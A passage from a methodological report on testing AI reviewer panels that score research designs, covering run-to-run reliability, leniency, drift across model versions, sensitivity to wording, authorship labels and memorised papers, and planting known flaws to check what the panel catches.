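Low reliability also limits agreement with any outside standard. A score's expected correlation with any other measure is at most the square root of its reliability, which is 0.63 for an ICC of 0.40 and 0.88 for the five-run average. A panel that agrees poorly with experts may therefore just need more runs.

Huang and Zhou found that averaging five direct ratings raised the correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.482 on 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of human scores. They also tried Elo ratings, a method from chess, by having the model repeatedly pick the better of two papers. With the same number of calls to the model, this reached only 0.410. This is some evidence for repeating a simple rating before setting up pairwise comparisons when the budget is fixed.

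Averaging more runs doesn't correct the model's leniency, though. Its single direct ratings averaged 2.13 points higher than the human scores, and 97% were between 6 and 8. With an acceptance mark of 6, the model rejected only 4.3% of the papers that humans had scored below 6.

Moving the pass mark is a better remedy for leniency. When Huang and Zhou set it so that the model rejected the same share of submissions as humans did, kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112. That is still poor agreement, and to use this method a researcher first needs to know roughly what share of designs should fail.

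GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and abstracts usually report results, so 0.417 does not predict the figure for a current panel reading designs. The distinction between noise and leniency should carry over, because it follows from how averages work. When the model scored five papers in one prompt, a paper's position affected its score even though Huang and Zhou had randomised the order, so each design should have its own session.

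### Why identical scores can mislead

Many studies report a simpler figure, the share of items that receive the same score every time. This figure doesn't account for how much scores differ between items. Suppose one reviewer gives every design a 6 in two runs. It repeats 100% of its scores, but they carry no information about any design, and the ICC is undefined because the scores don't vary. A second reviewer uses scores from 2 to 9 and changes its score by one point on half of the designs. It repeats only 50% of its scores, but if the variance between designs is 5, its ICC is 5/5.25, or 0.95.

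Real automated reviewers can come close to the first case. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* compared six of them on 150 papers. Jev, one of the two most consistent, gave a different rating on a second review in about 5% of cases. It also rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions that year.

The figure also depends on the number of runs. For *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. According to Voss (2026), in the news report *56.5% Score Drift*, GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model and gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. The report's headline mislabels the 56.5% of papers with unchanged scores as the share that drifted.

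Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A reviewer that gave its usual score 94% of the time would do this for just over half of the papers, but in a test with only two runs, its scores would match about 89% of the time. Most of the changes were also small, with scores staying within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, depending on the model. A one-point change matters little for an excellent design, but it can reverse the verdict on the reminder study. Voss does not report how much scores varied between papers, so the ICC is unknown.

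The rule that turns ratings into a verdict can add instability of its own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked AI agents to write follow-up papers in directions that scientists had proposed. Other agents then judged these papers with long checklists. To choose a judge, Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each assess the same 52 submissions four times:

| Same result in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
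|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Passes the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Passes both integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Rating of a single integrity item | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Rating of a single item on the scientific task | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single items but less consistent on whole papers. A submission had to satisfy every item to pass a check, so one changed answer could reverse the result. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's changes were more often on items that decided the outcome, while GPT-6 Astra's were on submissions that had already failed on other items. GPT-6 Astra's 100% is another case of uniform scoring, since it never passed a submission on both checks.

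A design panel with a list of essential requirements has the same weakness. If a sound design must satisfy ten requirements, and the panel passes it on each one in 97% of runs, the design passes all ten only 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of the time. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the majority of the four answers on each item before applying the rule, and they counted a tie as a failure. A panel can do the same with the methodologist's veto, so that one stray rating doesn't block a design.

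A coarse rating scale can hide differences between papers that a model is able to judge. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rate 24 papers from 1 to 4. Each model gave 23 of the papers a 2, and every rating stayed the same when Guo ran the models again. On a separate set of papers with known decisions, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. The probability that an accepted paper scored higher than a rejected one, counting ties as half, was 0.49 for one model and 0.51 for the other. These probabilities rose to 0.66 and 0.72 when Guo asked the same models for each paper's percentile among all submissions. If most designs receive the same score, a researcher should try a finer measure, such as percentiles, before concluding that the panel can't tell them apart.

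### When the provider replaces the model

All these results apply to one model, and models differ greatly in what they pass. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 100% of the articles received a recommendation of major revision or rejection. Most users would expect some change when they switch to a different company's model, but they may not expect it from an update. Updates are frequent; Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

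Guo's audit measured this version drift directly. Between 8 and 15 November 2026, twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027. Human reviewers had already posted their first scores, but the conference had made no decisions, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. Some models recognise papers with known decisions, which is why this timing matters. Guo turned off web access and gave each model the official review form and each paper's main text, without the authors' names. The models rated each paper on the form's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), then gave its percentile in answer to a follow-up question.

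All twenty models received the same 24 papers, eight each with low, middling and high human scores. Human reviewers put 31% of their ratings on the accept side, meaning a 3 or a 4. The models of two providers changed as follows:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
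| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | early September | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | late September | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% |

Because 24 papers is a small sample, Guo publicly registered a further test and then repeated the comparison on randomly drawn submissions. On 183 papers, the share on the accept side fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from the reject side to the accept side in either comparison.

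This is much larger than run-to-run noise. When Guo re-ran the oldest and newest version in each line on the main sample, at most 5 of the 24 papers moved on or off the accept side, some in each direction. But not every update makes a model stricter. Of eleven steps between consecutive generations, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less. The OpenAI models were strict throughout and never put more than 29% of the papers on the accept side.

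Stating the expected pass rate in the prompt did not correct the models' pass rates in Guo's test. Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%. Opus 5.5's pass rate stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. The instruction may have failed because a model that sees one paper at a time can't compare it with the rest of the batch.

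#### Rankings change less

The two Opus versions agreed much more on how papers ranked than on how many should pass. On 57 further papers, their percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73, but the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated more strongly, at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the update changed the ranking somewhat.

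Rankings in other product lines were less stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen correlated at 0.77 on 60 papers but only 0.44 on the main sample. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, neither of which put any papers on the accept side, correlated at 0.10. A user can't assume that the ranking is the same after an update without checking it.

The rankings seem to be informative. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, while a third human's ratings correlated at 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to +0.42, so the model's lead over the third human is uncertain.

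#### Swapping the critiques

Guo then looked for the stage at which the verdict changes. A model first writes a critique of the paper and then turns it into a rating. Guo took the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of the same 57 papers and removed all scores and every sentence about acceptance. Each version then rated both sets of critiques in new sessions, without seeing the papers. The table gives the share of critiques that received a 3 or 4:

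| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowers the share by 25 points in the first column and 37 in the second, an average of 31. Replacing the older scorer with the newer one raises the share by 19 or 7 points, depending on which critiques are scored, an average of 13. In their full reviews, Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%, a gap of 44 points. Opus 4.6 was 33 points more generous in its full reviews than when rating its own stripped critiques, while Opus 5.5 was only 7 points more generous. This difference accounts for the remaining 26 points of the gap (31 − 13 + 26 = 44).

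The critiques therefore explain a large part of the drift. In a second test, on the 22 papers in the main sample that both versions had reviewed, the scorer could also read the paper. Opus 5.5 then scored 14 points more harshly, but the change of critique still accounted for 36 points of the 68-point gap between the versions. When the two Gemini models scored without the paper, the change of critique accounted for 51 points of their 71-point gap. It made little difference for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both rated nearly all the stripped critiques 1 or 2.

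Harsher wording is only part of the reason. When GPT-6.1 Sol rated the Opus critiques of 79 papers, the share rated as accept was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5's critiques than for Opus 4.6's. Guo then had another model rewrite every critique in neutral language while keeping each technical point, and the gap was still 24 points. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A person might judge some of them differently, but Opus 5.5 was apparently finding more problems rather than inventing them.

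Subtracting a constant from a design panel's scores therefore won't fully undo the effect of an update, because the comments change too. If the new version raises more objections, a methodologist with a veto may block more designs. The effect could be larger than on papers, since a one-page plan leaves out many details and a reviewer could object to their absence. Guo tested only papers, so a panel's users need to check this on their own designs.

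#### The tests still to come

Guo's comparisons show that the versions disagree, but not which version is right. Guo fixed four analysis plans and the scoring program before ICLR's decision date of 16 December 2026, and timestamped them in the Bitcoin blockchain as proof. The plans use up to 1,000 randomly drawn submissions reviewed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and smaller numbers reviewed by the Opus and Gemini pairs.

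Guo will first test whether a model's percentiles predict acceptance as well as one human reviewer's first score, again using the probability that an accepted paper scores higher than a rejected one. Guo will call the two comparable if their values differ by no more than 0.05. Guo will also test whether the percentiles add anything to the average human score and whether two versions of a model rank the decided papers equally well. A good result would support using the rankings across model updates, but it would be weaker evidence about designs, which have no results yet.

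### What to fix and record

A panel's score can't be compared with a later one unless the researcher knows how the panel produced it. For the reminder study, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Claude Opus 5.5 through Claude Code, high reasoning effort |
| Prompts | Role prompts, scale and combining rule, saved in full |
| Runs | Five, all on 4 December 2026 |
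| Scores | 5.75, 5.50, 6.25, 5.75, 6.00 |
| Mean and spread | Mean 5.85, standard deviation 0.29 |
| Verdicts | Two passes and three fails with a pass mark of 6 |
| Rank | Sixth of ten on the mean, fourth to eighth in single runs |

The model's name doesn't fully describe the setup, because the program used to reach the model may add instructions. When Guo replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with a single line, the share of accept ratings from Opus 4.6 fell from 82% to 57%, while all of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same. Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works before it answers, mattered less in Guo's test. Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers the same rating at medium effort as at a much higher setting.

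The spread helps the researcher interpret a result near the pass mark. With five runs, the standard error of the mean is 0.29/√5, or 0.13. The reminder study's mean is 0.15 below the mark, slightly more than one standard error, so "borderline" describes it better than "fail". The researcher could add runs, but fixing the self-selection problem is probably a better use of time.

Ranks are worth recording because they carry over more easily to a new version of the model. Guo used percentiles to select each Opus version's top 30% of 56 papers. The two versions agreed on whether to select a paper for about 46 of them, compared with 32 when Guo used the raw ratings. Selecting by rank didn't clearly improve agreement with human scores, though. Researchers also still need a score and a pass mark to decide whether a design is good enough to run, because even the best of ten may not be.

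Guo recommends rechecking any pass mark against human judgements for each model version. A design panel's users can keep the twenty designs from the repeatability test as a reference set, preferably with expert ratings, and score them with both versions while the old one is still available. If the order is much the same but fewer designs pass with the new version, they can reset the pass mark. If the order differs by more than it does between two runs of the same version, they should rescore all the competing designs with the new version, because the old and new scores are not comparable.

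## Testing whether the score comes from the design or from the model's prior

A panel can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still make little use of the design. For example, it might give lower scores to any study of students and higher scores to any text that sounds confident. These features are the same in every run, so the scores stay steady and the intraclass correlation is high. To find out what the scores depend on, a researcher has to change one feature of the text at a time.

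The model's prior is the judgement it would give about a topic, an author or a style before taking in the details of the design. Some priors are useful, such as the expectation that comparing volunteers with people who decline will mislead. A useful prior also stops affecting the score when the details show that it doesn't apply. If the researcher assigns the treatment at random, for example, the concern about volunteers no longer applies and the score should rise. An irrelevant prior, such as a preference for famous universities, has no bearing on whether the study can answer its question, and no improvement to the design removes it.

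Preferences among topics are harder to classify. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) reports scores from two models for 73,489 articles from health and life-science journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to surveys and studies of patients or students. The word "students" appeared in 1.8% of articles in the lower-scoring half and 0.4% in the upper half, so the reminder study might start at a disadvantage. Thelwall notes that the gap could reflect real differences in quality. But Gemma 3 27B ranked topics differently, with relatively higher scores for machine learning, so at least one model must be biased.

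Five tests help to separate these possibilities:

| Test | What a panel that uses the design should do | Tried so far on |
|---|---|---|
| Score the question alone | Give scores that differ from those for the full design | Finished papers |
| Swap the methods of two designs | Move the scores with the methods | Apparently nothing |
| Rewrite the text, keep the content | Keep the scores the same | Finished papers |
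| Change only the stated authorship | Keep the scores the same | Papers and AI-written proposals |
| Ask whether the model recognises the work | Do equally well on work it doesn't know | Finished papers |

### Scoring the question alone

If the panel gives much the same score to a bare question as to the full design, the method can't have contributed much to the score. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported results close to this for three review systems running on GPT-4o. One gave papers an average of 4.83 out of 10 from the title alone, 5.76 with the abstract and introduction added, and 5.82 for the whole text. Another wrote a fluent review of an empty file and praised its novel methodology. These models are old, but invented content may still be a problem. The reviewers tested in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) described figures they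 had not been given.

Average scores can stay similar while individual papers' scores change, because rises and falls can cancel out, so rankings are more informative. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to review papers with their long-term impact in mind. On 1,000 papers, the rank correlation used to measure its accuracy fell only from 0.776 to 0.741 when the model was given the title and abstract without the body. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) also reports that the full text adds little when models compare papers.

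Researchers disagree about what this means. According to *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT's scores were best when it saw only the title and abstract, which suggests that it was guessing a plausible score instead of evaluating the research. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) gives an explanation more favourable to the model, which is that the abstract contains the main information and the rest may distract it. Testing the model on papers can't easily settle this, because an abstract usually summarises the methods and results. The test should be clearer for designs, because a research question such as "Do weekly text reminders raise attendance at evening classes?" contains neither.

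A researcher can run it on the twenty designs from the repeatability test. The panel scores each question five times and each full design five times, always in new sessions, and the researcher correlates the two sets of averages. Noise in both sets lowers this correlation, so it needs a correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_{\text{question}} \times R_{\text{full}}}}$$

Here *R* is the reliability of each five-run average. If both averages have a reliability of 0.77, as in the earlier example, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.45/0.77 = 0.58. Squaring this gives 0.34, so the question alone accounts for about a third of the stable differences between the full scores. An observed correlation of 0.75 would become 0.97, and the details of the designs would have almost no effect on the ranking. Twenty designs give only a rough estimate, since the 95% interval around the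 observed 0.45 runs from about 0.01 to 0.74.

Some correlation is legitimate because questions differ in how much they matter, so the calculation is worth repeating for each role. The editor's score should depend partly on the question, but the methodologist's should depend on it very little, since the question leaves out how students come to receive reminders. In its comments, a methodologist that sees only the question should answer "not stated in the design", and any criticism it makes of the control group is invented.

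### Swapping the methods

Suppose the same college plans a second study, in which it offers free bus passes to 200 students and compares attendance over one term. This study assigns the passes at random. The two studies are similar enough that a researcher can swap their methods sections and change only the name of the treatment. After the swap, the reminders are assigned at random, and the bus passes go to students who sign up for them.

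Two imaginary panels might give these average scores over five runs:

| Version | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, question only | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Bus passes, question only | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Reminders, original method (volunteers) | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Bus passes, original method (random) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reminders, swapped method (random) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Bus passes, swapped method (volunteers) | 6.0 | 7.0 |

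Both panels give the original designs the same scores, and both seem to have rewarded random assignment. The swap shows that only panel A did. The effect of the method is the average gain from random assignment over the two topics, and the effect of the topic is the average gain from bus passes over the two methods. For panel A these are

$$M = \frac{(7.0-5.8)+(7.2-6.0)}{2} = 1.2 \qquad T = \frac{(6.0-5.8)+(7.2-7.0)}{2} = 0.2$$

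The two effects always add up to the gap between the original designs, here 1.4 points. For panel B they are reversed, at 0.2 for the method and 1.2 for the topic. Its question-only scores also suggest that it scores mostly on the topic, since they are almost the same as its scores for the full designs. Panel B may be right that bus passes are the better idea, but it also gives 7.0 to a comparison that can't answer the question.

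If each five-run average has a standard error of 0.13, as in the reminder study's record, each effect has the same standard error. The effects of 1.2 are therefore much larger than the noise, but those of 0.2 could be chance. One pair covers only one kind of flaw, so a proper test needs perhaps twenty pairs with different flaws.

If two studies both score lower after their methods are swapped, the panel may just be reacting to methods that fit the new questions badly. Swapping the methods of two equally sound randomised studies is a good control, because the scores should hardly change.

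No published study seems to have run this test on research designs. The closest is the check by Liang and colleagues described earlier, in which GPT-4's comments rarely matched human comments on a different paper. The comments were therefore unlikely to be generic, but a panel can write specific comments and still base its score on the topic.

### Rewriting the text

A panel's score shouldn't change when only the wording does. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested this on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four styles: with features typical of native English writing, with features typical of non-native writing, with confident wording and with hedged wording. They instructed it to leave the scientific content alone, and all the versions were grammatical. Six models then reviewed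 the versions and scored them from 1 to 10.

Confident wording raised the scores of all six:

| Reviewer | Confident / hedged version scored higher | Mean score, confident / hedged | Accepted in confident / hedged version only | SD of repeated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% / 1.0% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% / 2.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% / 10.1% | 1.24 |
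| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% / 7.9% | 0.85 |

The last column comes from ten papers that each model reviewed ten times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap of 0.4 points is slightly smaller than the noise in a single review, so it would go unnoticed on one paper, but averaging more runs wouldn't remove it. The preference for the confident version is easier to tell from noise in the verdicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its verdict on about 25% of the papers, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on about 24%, and most of these papers passed only in the confident version.

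Hedging is arguably part of the content, since "may reduce" is a weaker claim than "reduces". An automatic check of factual consistency gave the hedged versions the lowest score, 0.895 out of 1, but this rose to 0.935 when Macharla Vasu and colleagues ignored hedging and boosting words. The hedging was also heavy, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. Hedged versions scored lower than the originals with all six models, while confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. Someone writing a design therefore has more to gain from avoiding needless hedging than from sounding bold.

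The native and non-native versions received nearly the same scores, and no reviewer's preference was statistically significant. To check that the test could detect a preference for native writing, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style. With that instruction, the native version scored higher 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The null result without the instruction is therefore fairly convincing for these rewrites.

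Agreement with human reviewers doesn't rule out this kind of bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident wording, yet its scores agreed best with the human reviewers' scores, and slightly better than the humans agreed with one another.

The effect could be larger on designs, because a plan describes work that hasn't happened and an honest author writes "we expect" and "may" more often than in a finished paper. Admitting a weakness seems safer than hedging. When Guo deleted the stated limitations and negative results from 21 papers, the percentiles the models gave them fell by about one point on average, which could easily be chance. The reminder study can therefore state that some students will leave.

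To run this test on designs, a researcher needs a confident and a hedged version of each one. A colleague should confirm that both versions have the same sample, measures, comparison and analysis. If the panel scores one version higher, a single model can rewrite all the competing designs in the same plain style before the panel scores them.

### Work written by a model

The same question arises when some researchers draft their designs with a model and others don't. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025; since updated with 2026 models) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 papers that an AI system wrote from the same keywords. The system predicted its results instead of running experiments, but it couldn't claim a larger improvement than the matching human paper. A simulated conference with three reviewers, an author reply and an area chair then scored each paper from 1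 to 10.

| Reviewer model | Mean score, human / AI | Accepted, human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 47% / 71% |

The differences of 0.14 to 0.33 points are smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.5 that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5. These differences still had a large effect on acceptance because so many papers scored close to the pass mark of 6.

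These papers also differ in substance, so the scores alone don't prove a bias. Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, without telling them who wrote each paper. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. Selecting the largest leads tends to pick ones inflated by chance, so the scores probably disagree less with human judgement across all 100 pairs.

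In a second check, which comes closer to a pure rewrite, a model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers while keeping the content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. An increase of that size could decide whether a design near the pass mark passes.

The agreement with experts on AI-written proposals in *IdeaScientist* and *InsightPro* may therefore not hold when such proposals are compared with a human-written plan.

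### Changing only the stated authorship

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published test closest to a design review. Ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style. The ten models first rated the proposals blind. Each model then rated matched proposals of its own and of other models, three times with the label "your own" and three times with the label "another language model", regardless of who wrote them.

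On a scale from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, and lowered feasibility by 0.12. Actual authorship made no significant difference. An effect of 0.2 is small compared with the noise in one run, but a program in which one model both drafts and reviews a design can easily avoid it by not telling the model which drafts are its own.

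Authors also increasingly have to state how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested whether that statement affects the score. It took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the AI-use section, with up to nine versions per paper. The stated use ranged from none, through help with writing, coding or research, to an agent that ran the experiments and an AI that did everything. Six reviewers gave each version they received two ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

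Saying that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer. The average changes lay between −0.07 and +0.13 points. Statements that gave AI a larger part had more effect:

| Reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 (not significant) | −4.12 |
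| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.45 |
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.42 |

These are changes from the "no AI" version when the reviewers gave a rating without first writing a review. Writing a review first usually reduced the penalty. For Flash, the penalty for a paper described as written entirely by AI shrank from 4.12 points to 0.51. Since the papers were identical, a panel's users might want to ask for reasons before the score.

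Two reviews of the same version differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the reviewer and setting, so most of the penalties for disclosing the use of an agent are no larger than the noise. They could still change decisions. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, the disclosure statement was added to one accepted paper at a time, and that paper was reviewed again. With the three reviewers that penalised disclosure significantly, the statement raised the share of accepted papers that were then rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points, compared with a second review without it.

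A reviewer may have good reason to distrust experiments that an AI ran by itself. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* argues that such doubt should lead to a closer check of the data and code, but these reviewers had checked neither. A study's design should state who will run it, because that can affect whether it is feasible, but it doesn't matter who polished the wording.

Evidence is mixed on whether author prestige affects a model's reviews. Ye and colleagues (2024) replaced the affiliations on 500 papers with those of leading universities, and the share with a positive rating rose from 36.8% to 40.8%. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of several kinds of author information, also found a preference for prestigious institutions. But author identity had almost no effect in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* Human reviewers can be far more sensitive to it. Lu, Luo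 and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, cite an experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper under an unknown author's name, compared with 23% under a Nobel laureate's.

Removing names, affiliations and AI-use statements is easy and seems to do little harm to the panel's judgements. When *ReviewGuard*'s model received papers without explicit author details, its rank correlation fell only from 0.776 to 0.768.

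### Work that the model recognises

Published papers are convenient test material because their outcomes are known, but the model may know those outcomes too. Suppose a researcher tests a panel on 100 old designs, half of which led to sound studies. The model recognises 40 of them from its training data and gets all 40 right. On the other 60 it is right 60% of the time. Its measured accuracy is

$$0.40 \times 100\% + 0.60 \times 60\% = 76\%$$

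The researcher should expect 60% on new designs. Removing the results section from a published paper doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained on the paper may have memorised the results.

Recognition doesn't always have this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when Guo expected about 5 acceptances. GPT-5.5, however, reportedly predicted acceptance equally well for papers it did and didn't recognise. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of the effect for each model.

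Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o review the 2024 conference versions of 276 finance papers. All of the journal publications came after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned from that data which papers were published. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of three leading journals within two years, a rise of 2.9 percentage points from a base of 6.5%. Only 18 papers appeared in those journals, so the estimate is uncertain.

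To check whether the model was relying on memory, the researchers asked it in a new session whether each paper had been published. It answered that it didn't know for 96% of the papers when given the title, and for 90% when also given the authors. When it claimed to know, its answer was usually a guess, and it claimed to know more often for papers that remained unpublished. Accounting for these answers barely changed the link between score and publication. The researchers then repeated the study with GPT-5, whose training data ended later. GPT-5 named the correct journal for four papers, and they dropped the two that had been submitted or online before its training cutoff.

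Checking dates is better protection than asking the model whether it knows a paper, because the paper may have influenced the model even if it answers no. The best test items are unpublished designs, or designs whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, tested with web search turned off. Applicants and journals hold many suitable plans, such as the first stage of registered reports. The outcome of a new design may take years to arrive. Until then, the swap test, which needs no outcomes, can at least show whether the panel responds to the method.

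### Unconventional questions

A prior can also lower the scores of questions that few people have asked. Thelwall cites earlier work in which language models gave higher scores to more predictable texts. If the same is true of designs, a panel might score the fifth study of reminders above the first study of an unusual topic.

The closest evidence comes from *LLM-REVal*. Li and colleagues paired machine-learning papers that exposed failures, risks or unfairness in existing models with more typical papers that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The critical papers scored 0.475 points lower than the method papers with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.313 points lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Revision didn't help much. After some of the critical papers went through five rounds of changes based on the models' own reviews, GPT-5.5's average score for them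 fell from 5.00 to 4.75.

A critical question isn't necessarily an unconventional one, so this evidence is indirect. Other results suggest that the direction depends on the reviewer. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of automated reviewers, the SEA system described the work as novel in 83% of its statements about novelty, compared with 62% for humans and 41% for the DeepReview system. Models also differ in what they criticise. Guo found that Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards criticised novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, while GPT and Gemini models did so in at most 21%.

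Novelty scores may also contain little information. In the finance study, scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but Lu and colleagues found no link for originality or significance with either GPT-4o or GPT-5. Giving GPT-4o a referee guide that stressed importance didn't help. Both models are now old, and publication in a leading journal is a conventional measure of success. Still, averaging novelty with soundness may add noise to the more useful soundness score.

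Human reviewers may have the same problem. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a 2016 study that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals. Scores varied systematically with a proposal's novelty and its distance from the evaluator's own field. Thelwall reports that experts in British research assessments also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research. A panel trained partly on human judgements could have learned these preferences.

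But this reply doesn't fully explain the gap in *LLM-REVal*. Each critical paper had the same human score as its partner, so the models marked it down further than people had. The same comparison would work for designs, although nobody seems to have tried it. A researcher would write pairs of designs with the same method, one with a familiar question and one with an unusual one, and have both the panel and human experts score them on the same scale. If the panel gives the unusual designs 5.5 and the familiar ones 6.5, while the experts give them 6.0 and 6.5, the panel's extra penalty is

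$$(5.5 - 6.5) - (6.0 - 6.5) = -0.5$$

The experts' own half-point penalty could be prejudice or good judgement, and only the results of the studies could settle which.

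## Planting known flaws to see what the panel catches

A panel whose scores depend on the method can still miss a serious flaw in it. To test for this, a researcher adds a known flaw to a sound design and checks whether the panel's comments identify it. Because the researcher already knows what the flaw is, the test doesn't need expert scores or the study's results.

### Building the test

Suppose the college repairs the reminder study's main weakness. It now assigns reminders at random to 100 of the 200 students and compares attendance over one term. A researcher could damage this version in four ways:

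| Flaw | What the edited design says | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Tuesday classes get reminders and Friday classes don't | The day could explain any difference |
| Underpowered sample | The study enrols 20 students | Only a very large effect would show up reliably |
| Measure that misses the concept | The outcome is the number of messages opened | Students can read a reminder and stay at home |
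| Outcome fixed by definition | Students count as "reached" if they come to the next class, and the study compares the attendance of reached and unreached students | Attendance is part of the definition of "reached" |

With 100 students per group, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. With ten per group, the same chance requires a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is far more than a text message is likely to achieve.

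Of these flaws, only the last fits easily into a bare research question, as in "Do students who come every week miss fewer classes?" The others need a plan. A test on designs could go as follows:

1. Collect 40 designs that experts consider sound and make one flawed copy of each, with ten copies for each kind of flaw.
2. Change as few words as possible, so that the edit doesn't stand out.
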